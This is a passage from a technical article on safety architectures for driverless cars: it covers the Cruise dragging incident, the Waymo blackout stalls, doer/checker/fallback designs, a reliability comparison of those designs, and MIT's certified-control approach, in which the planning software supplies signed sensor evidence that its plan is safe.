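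Even this need not have made the car move, since it was already in the outermost lane. But the edge of that lane was wrongly labelled on the car's map, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after coming to a halt.

A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout the movement. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because her body was resisting its motion and the rotation of its left rear wheel no longer matched that of the others. Comparing wheel rotations is much simpler and requires no knowledge of the scene, but it took four seconds to have an effect, and the car took another three to stop. Koopman notes that without this comparison, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

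Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman therefore classifies the problem as a functional insufficiency, the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers. A higher ASIL would not have been enough to prevent it, because collision software developed to ASIL D with the same design, and given the same position and map, would have made the same choice.

### What the recall changed

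Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems because a car might pull over when it should stay put after hitting a pedestrian lying low on the ground in its path (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, 2023). According to the filing, the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October, but the filing does not explain how. The recall corrected the response to one kind of collision, but the software must still select between pulling over and staying put.

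In an earlier version of the filing, *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At an average of 30 mph, that is between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 30 to 300 times the illustrative target of 10⁻⁸ used earlier with the harm-rate formula. In that formula, the defect would count towards s, the chance that the safe action fails.

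Koopman would go further than the recall. He thinks a car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath it, and that a brief wait for a remote operator is justified. Cruise's remote operators were connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. One operator later remembered seeing the pedestrian flung onto the hood. Koopman suspects that earlier public criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic encouraged Cruise's designers to make the car clear the lane quickly.

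### What the choice requires

E-Gas can cut torque without information about the car's surroundings because the driver is there to respond to them. A driverless car has to respond to its surroundings itself, and both of its obvious options, stopping where it is and pulling over, can kill someone.

Suppose a car has just hit something and stopped. Let p be the chance that a person is trapped against or under it, and q the chance that another vehicle will hit the car if it stays in its lane. If the two outcomes are equally bad, and pulling over carries no other risk, the car should pull over only when p is smaller than q. On a quiet city street q might be 1 in 10,000, so the software would have to be almost certain that nobody was trapped before pulling over. In a motorway lane at night q might be 1 in 20, and staying put would usually be the worse choice.

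To estimate p, a checker has to identify what the car hit and locate that person or object, which may be beside or beneath the car, where its sensors have the worst coverage. To estimate q, it has to determine what kind of road the car is on, how fast the traffic is moving and how easily other drivers can see the car. Pulling over also requires a clear path and an accurate estimate of where the road ends. These are perception tasks, though a map can help with some of them, and any component that performs them becomes part of the trusted base. The example car's checker can define "unsafe" with one line of arithmetic, but it still needs detailed perception to choose its safe action.

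Designers can avoid some of this by fixing the choice in advance. A rule that the car must stay still after a collision until a person approves movement needs only reliable contact detection, and it would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. But the rule does not take q into account, and it shifts the perception task to a remote operator, who needs a working connection, a useful view of the scene and enough time to answer.

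### When stopping is the hazard

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote operator for confirmation before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road.

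Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figure is for stoppages, and one car can stop several times. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 instances. At least three cars hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

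Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that a checker had rejected the cars' plans. The cars were waiting for permission to continue, but a checker that responds to doubt by stopping and calling a human would also leave them stopped and waiting. A two-minute stop at a junction may be harmless for one car, but when one cause stops many cars in the same district, they block traffic and each other while competing for the same operators. Whether stopping is safe then depends on how many other cars are doing it, which no single car's sensors can show.

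The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that a local failure of the mobile network would have cut the cars off from remote help. He also speculates that operators may have answered but the cars' software rejected everything they recommended. Waymo instead cites the backlog. Smith has long argued that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard that a stop must meet. He thinks a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not should arguably count as Level 3, which relies on a human to take over, and not as Level 4, in which the car must reach a minimal risk condition without help.

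Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This change, like the correction Cruise needed, depends on the software having more information about the car's situation.

Flooding has since caused problems both with cars failing to stop and with cars stopping in traffic. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which cars on faster roads might slow down for an impassable flooded lane but not stop. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the company paused its service there during a storm in November 2026, after several cars that could not navigate flooded streets caused traffic jams. Stopping is the right response to deep water on a fast road, but on a city street it may only shift the danger to people stuck behind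 the car.

Avoiding one hazard can also take a car into another. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo acknowledges that its cars could drive at speed into motorway construction zones, either because they did not recognise the zone or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the state later barred Waymo from its freeways, calling the company's cars an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents.

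Choosing a safe action is hardest when the car's own systems have failed. A table reproduced by Exponent shows that Cruise ranked its responses to malfunctions by how much driving ability remained. A car with a moderate fault would pull over. One that had lost part of its main driving system would use a secondary system to slow down gradually while steering away from high-risk places such as junctions. One that had lost the main system completely would stop quickly in its lane, wherever it was.

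Something similar may have happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of the road. Police blamed a "system failure", but the cause was still under investigation when Reuters (2026) reported their statement the next day. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the suspected failure triggered safety stops, that some cars stopped on an expressway, and that there were minor collisions but no reported injuries. According to The Republic, some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. Gioino (2026) reports that the longest wait was two hours.

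If the cars stopped because they could no longer drive reliably, they could not safely have used the failed systems to pull over. A designer who wants a car to leave its lane in that condition has to provide another way to perceive the road and steer, such as a separate fallback controller with its own sensors.

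## Doer/checker/fallback designs for driverless highway driving

When a checker rejects a path on a highway, someone or something else has to drive the car until it stops. E-Gas and openpilot rely on the driver to do this. A driverless car can't, and *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* describes simply stopping in the left lane of a highway or in a tunnel as risky. Designers therefore add a fallback, a separate controller that performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as crossing to the hard shoulder and stopping there.

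An emergency path stored in advance, like those Stahl and colleagues use on the racetrack, is only a partial substitute. A car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs 7.5 seconds to stop. Crossing two lanes of traffic first takes longer, and a van that was 40 metres behind when the software stored the path may be alongside by then. The fallback therefore has to keep perceiving the road and adjusting its path throughout the manoeuvre.

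The Austrian supplier TTTech Auto wants such a system to fail no more than about 10⁻⁸ times per hour, because the occupants may be asleep. The company's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* points out that this is roughly one failure in ten thousand years, and that the chips and software inside the system fail much more often.

### What the fallback adds to the trusted base

In the Simplex architecture, the switching logic checks the complex controller but not the backup. Koopman, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, a patent held by Carnegie Mellon University, point out that the backup must therefore have high integrity and keep working when other parts fail. This requirement is reasonable for a backup that only brakes. But a backup that changes lanes in traffic needs perception and a planner, and designers adopted a checker because those are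 difficult to develop to ASIL D. They can avoid this difficulty by having a checker guard the backup too, but then the car's safety depends on more checking.

The fallback must also be ready at any moment. It may go unused for months, and a fault that develops in that time could stay hidden until the doer fails. The three designs below therefore keep the fallback running while the doer drives.

The fallback must also have somewhere to take the car. Suppose the doer begins to overtake a long line of lorries. Its path would not cause a collision, so a checker that checks only for collisions accepts it, but the lorries then block the way to the hard shoulder for half a minute. The definition of unsafe has to cover paths that leave the fallback nowhere to take the car, as well as paths that lead to a collision.

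Finally, a selector has to switch between the doer and the fallback. If neither is usable, the car needs a last-resort stop, a stored braking command that doesn't account for current surroundings.

### Kopetz's channel-wise design

In 2020 the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz proposed a design in which one checker judges both the doer and the fallback. Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, call it channel-wise and describe its working cycle:

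1. The doer plans a path for normal driving, and the fallback plans a minimal risk manoeuvre. Each also works out the matching steering, engine and brake commands.
2. Both send their output to the checker (the "monitoring system") and to the selector (the "decision system").
3. The checker compares each path with its own model of the car's surroundings and sends its verdicts to the selector.
4. The selector forwards the doer's commands if the checker has approved them. Otherwise it forwards the fallback's. If it has no approved commands, the car makes the last-resort stop.

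A broken doer could send a safe path to the checker and a dangerous one to the selector. To catch this, the selector forwards everything it receives to the checker, which compares the two versions.

According to TTTech Auto, the doer, checker and fallback may each fail in any way, including by sending arbitrary messages. Only the selector must have limited ways of failing. It consists of two identical units, and engineers can build each with established techniques such as lockstep, in which two processors run the same instructions and compare results.

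TTTech Auto tested a model of the design with software that explores every possible combination of failures, and reports that the design is safe. Such results concern the connections between the parts and assume that a working checker can recognise an unsafe path. A related proof by Mehmed and colleagues treats the check as an abstract function and does not define a safe path. It also assumes that only one unit fails at a time, and does not cover unsafe paths that the checker misses.

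Mehmed and colleagues wanted to reduce false interventions, which in Kopetz's design would trigger the fallback unnecessarily. In their proposal, the checker sends its estimate of the free space to the doer, which plans only within the area that is free in both its own estimate and the checker's. The checker then has no reason to reject the path. A faulty checker cannot make the doer less safe by sending a wrong estimate, because the overlap is never larger than the doer's own free space. However, the car drives more cautiously because the doer must also stay within the checker's coarser estimate.

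### The layer-wise design

In the Carnegie Mellon patent, the fallback has its own checker. The "primary" planner (the doer) and the "safing" planner (the fallback) may both fail in any way, "even maliciously", so each has a "safety gate" that blocks unsafe output. The gates must have high integrity, but they may stop sending output when they fail. A priority selector forwards the primary output if it receives one, and otherwise the safing output. If it receives neither, it triggers a last-resort stop that applies the brakes and cuts the throttle.

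A gate checks a path by laying it over a grid map of the surroundings and simulating the car driving along it. The gate rejects the path if the car would enter an occupied cell. Koopman and colleagues expect this to be far simpler than planning, because a planner has to search an enormous number of possible paths, while a gate evaluates only one.

The safing planner starts a new search whenever the map or the car's state changes. It first tries maximum braking to a stop at the side of the road. If that is impossible, it looks for the stop that departs least from the original path, then allows larger and larger changes of heading until it reaches the steering limit. Every safing path must end at a standstill. Otherwise the car might swerve around a tree at full speed and then be unable to stop for a boulder that was out of sensor range when the swerve began.

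The safing side also restricts the doer. It issues a "permissive envelope", such as a range of accelerations and changes of curvature that would keep the safing path achievable, and the primary gate rejects anything outside it. The safing gate stores the last safing path it approved and rechecks it against the map at every step. If the safing planner fails, the car follows the stored path to a stop, because Koopman and colleagues consider driving without an emergency option inherently unsafe.

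The patent repeats this arrangement for planning a path and for executing it, so the full system has four doers and four gates. None of the doers needs high integrity, but all four gates do.

The weakness is that both planners and both planning gates read the same map, which Koopman and colleagues assume shows every obstacle. As with the shared camera network described earlier, an obstacle that perception misses causes both the doer and the checker to fail. The patent suggests extending the pattern to perception but does not specify how.

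It also treats the last-resort stop as an acceptable outcome, since the safety requirement is only that the vehicle does not collide with obstacles. In the implementation the patent describes, the vehicle makes such a stop if either gate crashes at the execution stage. On a busy motorway, this would leave the car standing in a traffic lane.

### AD-EYE and its simplified perception

Researchers at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, instead gave the checker and fallback their own perception. Drago and colleagues call this design AD-EYE, though the name properly belongs to the simulation platform that Mohan and Törngren built to try out such designs (*AD-EYE*, 2019).

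A "nominal channel" drives the car. A supervisor has one part that monitors this channel and another that plans safe stops. *Architecting Safety Supervisors* recommends giving the supervisor a simplified model of the world and its own set of highly reliable sensors, which could be developed from those in today's active safety systems.

The supervisor checks two sets of constraints. Internal constraints concern the health of the nominal channel and are violated if, for example, the channel reports an error or the car deviates from the path the channel planned. External constraints concern the traffic situation. If the estimated risk over the next few seconds exceeds a threshold, the nominal channel should begin a safety manoeuvre, and the supervisor takes over if it does not.

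The KTH researchers report as a key lesson that it was difficult to write constraints covering all the relevant hazards. They leave open whether the supervisor can compensate for weaknesses in the nominal channel's perception. Simpler, more defensive perception might catch some obstacles that the nominal channel overlooks, but it could also cause false interventions. This is a large gap for a learned doer, which can overlook a truck even when no component has broken down.

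In Mohan and Törngren's case study, the nominal channel received simulated sensor data affected by weather, lighting and hidden objects, while the supervisor received exact positions from the simulator. The study showed that the supervisor could disconnect the nominal channel and stop the car when given perfect information, but it did not test the supervisor's simplified perception.

In this design, no component checks the fallback's paths. The nominal channel can monitor a "live signal" from the supervisor and stop the car if it loses the signal, but as with any heartbeat check, a faulty supervisor can keep sending the signal.

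| | Channel-wise | Layer-wise | AD-EYE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What checks the doer | A monitor with its own model of the surroundings | A safety gate | A supervisor with simplified perception |
| What checks the fallback | The same monitor | A second safety gate | Nothing |
| Where the checker gets its picture of the road | Its own perception | A map shared with the planners | Its own perception |

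### The Autonomous working group

Several of the people behind these designs later helped compare them in a working group on safety and architecture. The group is part of The Autonomous, an industry community that TTTech Auto started in 2019. According to TTTech Auto's *Safety first*, the group first met in June 2021. It published its report in late 2023, with Martin Törngren of KTH and Ayhan Mehmed of TTTech Auto among the authors.

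Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) summarises the findings. The group collected designs from research papers and company publications and sorted them into three families. Monolithic designs have a single channel, symmetric designs have several equivalent channels, and asymmetric designs have channels with different roles. The group assessed them for availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity and safety in the absence of malfunctions (the subject of ISO 21448). The designs it found most suitable all combined a doer, a checker and a fallback. These designs keep the system available after a fault and make it easier to split an ASIL requirement. The group saw sufficient independence between the subsystems as a key difficulty and made it a topic for further work.

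This is a qualitative judgement by experts, some of whom had a stake in the result. *Coopetition as Enabler for Safe Self-Driving Cars* (Steiner, 2021), a set of slides from TTTech, presents the company's own checker product alongside the plans for the working group. The slides list collisions, instability, lane departure and speeding as examples of what a checker might test for. They label a path that passes such tests only "possibly safe", which is fair, because a checker with an incomplete definition of unsafe can miss some dangers.

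*The Safety Shell* (2023) argues that current methods for handling perception and planning weaknesses on the road cannot improve a car's safety enough without seriously reducing its ability to continue its journey. It proposes using several driving channels and a new method of choosing between them. In its numerical case studies, this design was at least as safe as the alternatives and kept the automation available more of the time.

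### A numerical comparison

Drago and colleagues compared the three designs with each other and with triple modular redundancy (TMR), using a driverless motorway system as their example. Two of the five authors work at TTTech Auto.

TMR uses voting instead of a checker. Three channels with different software each perform the whole driving task, and two identical voters look for a majority among their outputs. Healthy channels may choose different but equally safe paths, so the voters require outputs to be similar, not identical. The channels still sometimes disagree too much to form a majority, and the car then makes a last-resort stop. If only one channel is still producing output, the voters accept whatever it sends.

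The comparison uses a stochastic model, in which components fail at random times but at a constant average rate. A failed complex component either goes silent or becomes "erratic", meaning it produces wrong output, while a failed simple component only goes silent. Some faults disable several complex components at once. The state of the components determines whether the whole system is working, safe (the car has come to a controlled stop) or unsafe (it is out of control or in another hazardous condition). The model includes no repairs, so every car eventually ends up safe or unsafe, and software can calculate the probability of each outcome by any given time.

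| Parameter | Baseline | Values tested |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of a complex component | 10⁻⁵ per hour | Fixed |
| Failure rate of a simple component | 10⁻⁶ per hour | Fixed |
| Share of complex-component failures that are independent | 0.875 | About 0.8 to 0.95 |
| Chance that a failed complex component is erratic | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Chance that the last-resort stop succeeds | 0.85 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
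| Rate of disagreement between healthy TMR channels | Three cases | 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ per hour |

At these rates, a given complex component has about a 5 per cent chance of failing within 5,000 hours and a 30 per cent chance within 35,000 hours, the longest period for which the study followed the designs before calculating their long-run outcome. Safety here means the probability that the system has not become unsafe by a given time. Reliability means the probability that it is still working. The baseline results were as follows:

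| Design | Safety up to 35,000 hours | Reliability | Long-run chance of ending safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise | Highest | Below TMR with low or medium disagreement | Similar to TMR with low disagreement |
| Channel-wise | Second overall | Below AD-EYE | Second highest |
| AD-EYE | Below channel-wise | Between layer-wise and channel-wise | Highest |
| TMR, low disagreement | Falls below channel-wise as time passes | Among the highest | Below TMR with high disagreement |
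| TMR, medium disagreement | Below AD-EYE | Among the highest | Below TMR with high disagreement |
| TMR, high disagreement | Lowest | Lowest | Best of the TMR versions |

The average time until a system stopped working, whether safely or not, followed much the same order as reliability.

### Why the rankings change with time

The layer-wise design is the safest for the first 35,000 hours but one of the worst in the long run, because of how it responds to a first failure. The channel-wise design and AD-EYE try to stop the car after a first failure. The layer-wise design keeps driving if only the fallback's layer has failed, and TMR keeps driving on its remaining channels. Continuing to drive avoids the risks of an emergency stop at first, but it leaves the car with less protection when the next failure happens.

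Two invented designs show the effect. Design A ends its service at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and 5 per cent of those endings are unsafe. Design B keeps running through minor failures, so it ends its service at only 1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but 10 per cent of its endings are unsafe. After 5,000 hours, 0.7 per cent of the A cars and 0.5 per cent of the B cars have become unsafe, so B is safer at that point. The unsafe shares are equal at about 48,000 hours. In the long run every car ends its service, and B has twice as many unsafe endings as A.

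Another reason for the layer-wise design's early lead is that the other layer takes over if the checker goes silent, whereas in the channel-wise design and AD-EYE the car has to make a last-resort stop. In the layer-wise model, the car depends on that stop only after at least two component failures or one shared fault.

In the patent's implementation, however, the car stops if the safing planner fails, and a crash of the safing planner's gate blocks both the primary and the safing plans. Unlike the car in the layer-wise model, a car built to the patent would therefore not drive on without a fallback. Its long-run result would probably be closer to the channel-wise design's, and it might also lose some of its early lead, because a single gate crash can trigger the last-resort stop.

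The period relevant to a real car also matters. A private car driven for two hours a day would take 48 years to reach 35,000 hours, while a robotaxi driven for 16 hours a day would take six. Either would go to a workshop many times before then. If every car tested its fallback before each journey and did not set off with a broken one, failures could accumulate only within a single journey, and the long-run ranking would matter little in practice.

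Shared faults, which occur roughly 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour in the baseline, would then be the main concern. If every shared fault silenced both layers of the layer-wise design, and 15 per cent of the resulting last-resort stops went wrong, cars would become unsafe about 2 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, twenty times TTTech Auto's target. The study found that the share of independent failures hardly affected the long-run outcome, but this is weak evidence against the importance of independence, because without repairs separate failures have unlimited time to accumulate.

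When a larger share of failures were erratic, the long-run results for AD-EYE and the channel-wise design barely changed, because both try to stop at the first failure anyway. More of the layer-wise and TMR systems ended up unsafe, especially the layer-wise ones. AD-EYE and the channel-wise design also worked for longer on average, because a silent failure can trigger the last-resort stop at once, whereas a controlled manoeuvre after an erratic failure takes time. AD-EYE also worked for longer because nothing checks its fallback, so the car may continue for a long time with a fallback that would produce dangerous paths.

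Drago and colleagues caution that their parameter values are preliminary estimates agreed with The Autonomous working group, and that nobody has compared the results with real vehicles. The model also leaves out fault-detection delays and recovery from faults.

### Checkers that can give wrong verdicts

The study defines a simple component as one that is deterministic and fully verifiable, preferably by formal methods. Only the voters and selectors meet this definition. The study classes the channel-wise monitor, both layer-wise gates and AD-EYE's supervisor as complex. The checkers have the same failure rate as the doers, and an erratic checker can accept an unsafe path or reject a safe one.

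This contradicts the assumption that makes the doer/checker pattern attractive. The patent relies on gates that engineers can develop to high integrity and that go silent when they fail, whereas in the model a gate gives wrong verdicts after 30 per cent of its failures. Both positions can be defended because they include different components in the checker. A gate that compares a path with a finished map may well be simple enough to verify. A checker that builds its own map also contains perception software, which is much harder to verify. Mehmed and colleagues separate map-building from path-checking within their checker.

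If the study's classification is right, the simple, verifiable part of the fallback designs is the selector at the end of the chain. The selector has no information about the road, so it can reliably carry out the checker's decision but cannot detect whether that decision is wrong.

### A doer as reliable as its checker

The study does not test whether a low-integrity doer is acceptable, because it gives the doer and checker the same failure rate. Drago and colleagues chose equal rates because they had no reliable data for setting different ones, and they wanted any differences in the results to come from the architecture. This is sensible for comparing architectures, but the case for a QM planner depends on the checker being much more dependable than the doer.

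At the baseline values, the doer becomes erratic about 3 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, or once in 330,000 hours. The illustrative planner in the earlier harm-rate calculation produced an unsafe output once in a thousand hours, so with that planner the checker and fallback would have to act more than 300 times as often. The study reports that its rankings hold when the failure rates change uniformly, but a uniform change keeps the doer's and checker's failure rates equal.

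The model also treats a failure as permanent, but a learned planner may misjudge one unusual scene and then drive normally for months. A car that stopped for good after each such error would soon be useless, but if it kept driving, the same planner would encounter similar scenes again and the checker would have to catch the error every time.

### How good the last-resort stop has to be

The model's assumed success rate for the last-resort stop is 75 to 95 per cent. In the harm-rate calculation, the safe action could fail only about three times per million correct rejections. If the last-resort stop were the only safe action, its failure rate of 5 to 25 per cent would be roughly 17,000 to 83,000 times too high.

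With a fallback, the car needs the last-resort stop much less often. At the baseline success rate of 85 per cent, the fallback would have to bring the car to safety after all but about 2 in 100,000 rejections. The study doesn't show that a fallback could do this, because it counts every manoeuvre by a correctly working fallback as safe. The Cruise collision showed that a car can pull over as planned and still injure someone.

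The last-resort stop is a problem even with the study's much more reliable doer. In the channel-wise design, the monitor fails alone and silently about 6 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour (10⁻⁵ × 0.875 × 0.7), and each time the car has to make a last-resort stop. If 15 per cent of these stops go wrong, the car becomes unsafe about 9 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, ninety times TTTech Auto's target. If only 5 per cent go wrong, the rate is 3 × 10⁻⁷, still thirty times the target. The stop would have to succeed more than 99.8 per cent of the time to meet the target, even if nothing else in the car ever failed. Building the braking command more carefully would not be enough, because the stop's success also depends on whether the driver behind can stop in time.

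## Certified control: making the doer supply the evidence

A checker that uses the doer's perception shares its errors, but giving the checker its own perception software may make it too complex to verify. Jackson and colleagues concluded that even a simplified perception system for the checker would not work. Their alternative, certified control, leaves the difficult perception to the doer but requires it to provide sensor readings as evidence that its plan is safe, and the checker examines only that evidence.

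### The "choose two" argument

Jackson and colleagues want a checker to be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive. A verifiable checker is small enough for engineers to prove it correct or test it exhaustively. A tolerant one makes few false interventions. A sensitive one has few misses across a wide range of ordinary conditions and prevents collisions instead of only making them less severe.

Jackson and colleagues argue that an ordinary checker cannot be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive all at once, because tolerance and sensitivity together require sophisticated perception. A checker can easily have two of these properties. One that never lets the car move is verifiable and sensitive, and one that approves every plan is verifiable and tolerant. One that applies the RSS rules using the car's full perception system can be tolerant and sensitive, but engineers are unlikely to be able to verify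 it.

The paper's example is falling snow, in which some of a lidar scanner's laser pulses bounce off flakes just ahead of the car. A simple checker might brake whenever more than a fixed share of the readings come from within the stopping distance. Suppose snow accounts for 15 per cent of the readings and a motorcycle for 8 per cent. With the limit at 10 per cent, the checker brakes for snow on an empty road, and in clear weather it lets the car hit the motorcycle. A limit below 8 per cent would catch the motorcycle but cause even more braking for snow, while a limit above 15 per cent would avoid braking for the snow but miss larger obstacles too. The checker therefore needs a filter that can tell snowflakes from solid objects, and engineers would have to verify that filter, since a faulty one could remove the motorcycle's readings along with the snow's.

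The example shows that one crude rule fails, but another simple rule might work. Readings from a motorcycle lie close together, whereas those from snowflakes are scattered, and the filter in Jackson and colleagues' own prototype uses this difference. The filter takes roughly 2,000 lines of code, a fifth the size of the seL4 kernel, so verifying it would be expensive but conceivable. The argument is stronger for cameras, because recognising objects in images generally takes a neural network.

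### How a certificate works

In certified control, each plan goes through these steps:

1. The sensor signs its readings with a cryptographic key, so that any later change to them is detectable.
2. The doer interprets the scene with whatever software it likes, including neural networks, and decides what to do.
3. The doer selects the readings that show its plan to be safe and leaves out the rest, such as those from snowflakes.
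4. It sends the checker a certificate containing the proposed action, the selected readings and, if necessary, an interpretation of them, such as the position of the lane lines.
5. The checker confirms the signatures and tests the readings against fixed rules, which the designers have justified in advance.
6. If the certificate passes, the action goes ahead. If it fails, a simpler controller stops the car, according to MIT CSAIL's *An Interlock for Self Driving Cars*, the project's web page.

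Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it, as in Sha's example of the sorted list, and the design relies on this difference. Another case is deciding whether two networks of points and lines are the same network drawn differently. Finding which point in one drawing corresponds to which in the other may take a long search, but a single pass through the lines shows whether a proposed matching is right. In snow, the doer has to decide which of thousands of readings come from flakes, while the checker only has to confirm that the remaining readings cover the lane.

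Some answers don't come with evidence that is easy to check. If the two networks are different, the doer has no matching to present, and the checker would apparently have to try every possibility. Jackson and colleagues accept that certified control may not suit algorithms that produce such answers.

### Why the doer cannot forge the evidence

The signatures prevent the doer from inventing or altering readings, but it can still choose which ones to send, so the rules have to make omissions harmless. *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars* (Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by much of the same group, states the principle that only the presence of readings may count as evidence, never their absence.

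A lidar reading from 60 metres away shows that a laser pulse travelled 60 metres without hitting anything. If the doer leaves out the readings from a truck 30 metres ahead, it has no readings from behind the truck to replace them, so the certificate has a gap and the checker rejects it. With a shared list of obstacles, nothing would reveal that the truck had been left out.

The doer could also send genuine readings from a moment ago, when the road was clear, so the sensor has to sign the time as well. Jackson and colleagues tested this with camera images. They wrote four malicious doers: one sent false lane lines, one altered the images or times, one sent old images, and one sent nothing. The checker detected all four. It accepted images up to 0.8 seconds old, which would be too lenient on a real road because a car at 20 m/s travels 16 metres in that time.

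Signing was not built into the test car's lidar system, but it was timed. Signing and verifying 100 readings took 1.4 milliseconds when the sensor and checker shared a secret key, and about half a second with RSA, a widely used public-key method. Signing with a shared key is fast enough, but the sensor and checker need a secure way to exchange the key first.

### Distance, spread and density

The lidar certificate supports one claim, that the lane ahead contains no obstacle above a certain size within the stopping distance. The checker tests three things:

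- **Distance:** every reading in the certificate comes from at least the stopping distance away.
- **Spread:** the readings extend across the whole width and height of the space the car will drive through.
- **Density:** the gaps between neighbouring readings do not exceed a set maximum.

Because the readings come from different distances, the checker first works out where each pulse crossed an imaginary wall at the stopping distance. If neighbouring pulses in a row are never more than δ apart on this wall, and the row reaches both edges of the lane, then any stretch of the row wider than δ must contain at least one pulse. The same reasoning applies vertically. An obstacle larger than the permitted gaps in both directions would therefore have blocked at least one pulse and produced a reading from inside the stopping distance, which the distance check rules out.

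The smallest obstacle that the certificate can exclude depends on the scanner, because software cannot make up for missing readings. The example car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. At that distance, a scanner with 64 rows about 0.3 degrees apart and readings every 0.14 degrees along each row leaves gaps of roughly 28 by 12 centimetres. A scanner with 16 rows 2 degrees apart, like the one in the experiment below, leaves vertical gaps of 1.75 metres, so an ordinary car could fit between two rows.

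The checker also needs the stopping distance, the position of the lane and the largest permitted gaps. In the prototype, these are parameters of the certificate. A production checker would have to get them from a trusted source, because a malicious doer could otherwise set the stopping distance to one metre and pass every test.

### The 2021 prototype

Jackson and colleagues tested the lidar certificate on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car with a lidar scanner and a camera. To simulate snow, they dropped scraps of paper in front of the car. The doer's filter removed readings with unusually few neighbours, and the checker accepted the certificate when the way ahead was clear. They then changed the filter so that it also removed plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The missing readings left gaps, so the density check failed and the checker blocked the car from driving on.

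These tests showed tolerance and sensitivity, but only for a few scenes arranged by the experimenters. The paper gives no rates of misses or false interventions. The checker also assumed the car was always travelling at its maximum speed, because the car could not measure its speed accurately enough.

The checker had 32 lines of code and the doer 2,162, nearly 70 times as many. However, 2,064 of the doer's lines belonged to two general-purpose libraries, and only 98 were specific to producing the certificate. The comparison is still reasonable, because a checker with its own snow filter would have needed those libraries in its trusted base. The difference would be far larger if the doer were a neural network.

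Much of the checker's simplicity came from moving work to the doer. The checker sorted the readings in the first version, but in the second the doer had to supply them already sorted, which removed Python's built-in sorting function from the trusted base. The car ran the first version, but the line count and the proof apply to the second.

Jackson and colleagues first proved by hand that the 32 lines correctly test the conditions in the specification, by writing down what must be true at each point in the program. They then proved that these conditions exclude obstacles above the stated size. They also checked the central step, the argument about gaps, with Z3, a program that searches for counterexamples, and it found none for rows of 3 to 99 readings. The proof assumes that the certificate contains data of the right types. Python does not enforce this, so they expect a production version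 to use a stricter language.

Lane lines were harder to certify. The doer submitted a camera image and the lane lines it had found, and the checker tested whether the lines were parallel, the right distance apart and matched by markings in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, the checker caught several lane-detection errors, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. But it also rejected correct lines when the paint was faded or other cars hid the markings, and each check took about 0.18 seconds, which is too slow for use on the road. The checker needed 325 lines of code, compared with 1,072 for a simple doer. Jackson and colleagues consider the lane certificate inherently less trustworthy than the lidar certificate, because a lane line is a social convention and not a physical obstacle.

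A band of sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane line in an image. To exclude such cases, "Certified Control" added lidar readings showing that the line lies on the ground. The checker then correctly rejected a strip of tape on a raised platform. But the doer supplied no evidence that it had located the ground correctly, so the software that located the ground remained in the trusted base.

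### What followed

MIT and the Toyota Research Institute collaborated on the project, with some funding from Toyota. By April 2022, MIT CSAIL had filed a patent and was moving the checkers to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

Guajardo and colleagues had already used CARLA to test a richer certificate, in which the doer sorts the lidar readings into separate objects and gives each object's velocity. The checker tests whether the readings in each object are close together and moving similarly, whether any part of the view is missing, whether the supposed road surface is at ground level, and whether each object is far enough away. One scenario resembled the Uber crash in Arizona, with a bicycle crossing the road. The checker determined that the bicycle was too close, and it would have applied the brakes. The doer had grouped the readings correctly here, so the test showed that the distance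 rule worked but not that the checker could catch a perception error.

The richer certificate also weakens the rule about absence. Pulses that travel into the sky never return, so the density check would fail on a clear road with nothing behind it. Guajardo and colleagues therefore require the certificate to include such pulses as readings at infinite distance. But a very dark surface can also absorb a pulse and keep it from returning. Unless the sensor can distinguish the two cases, it will sign a reading that records the dark object as open sky.

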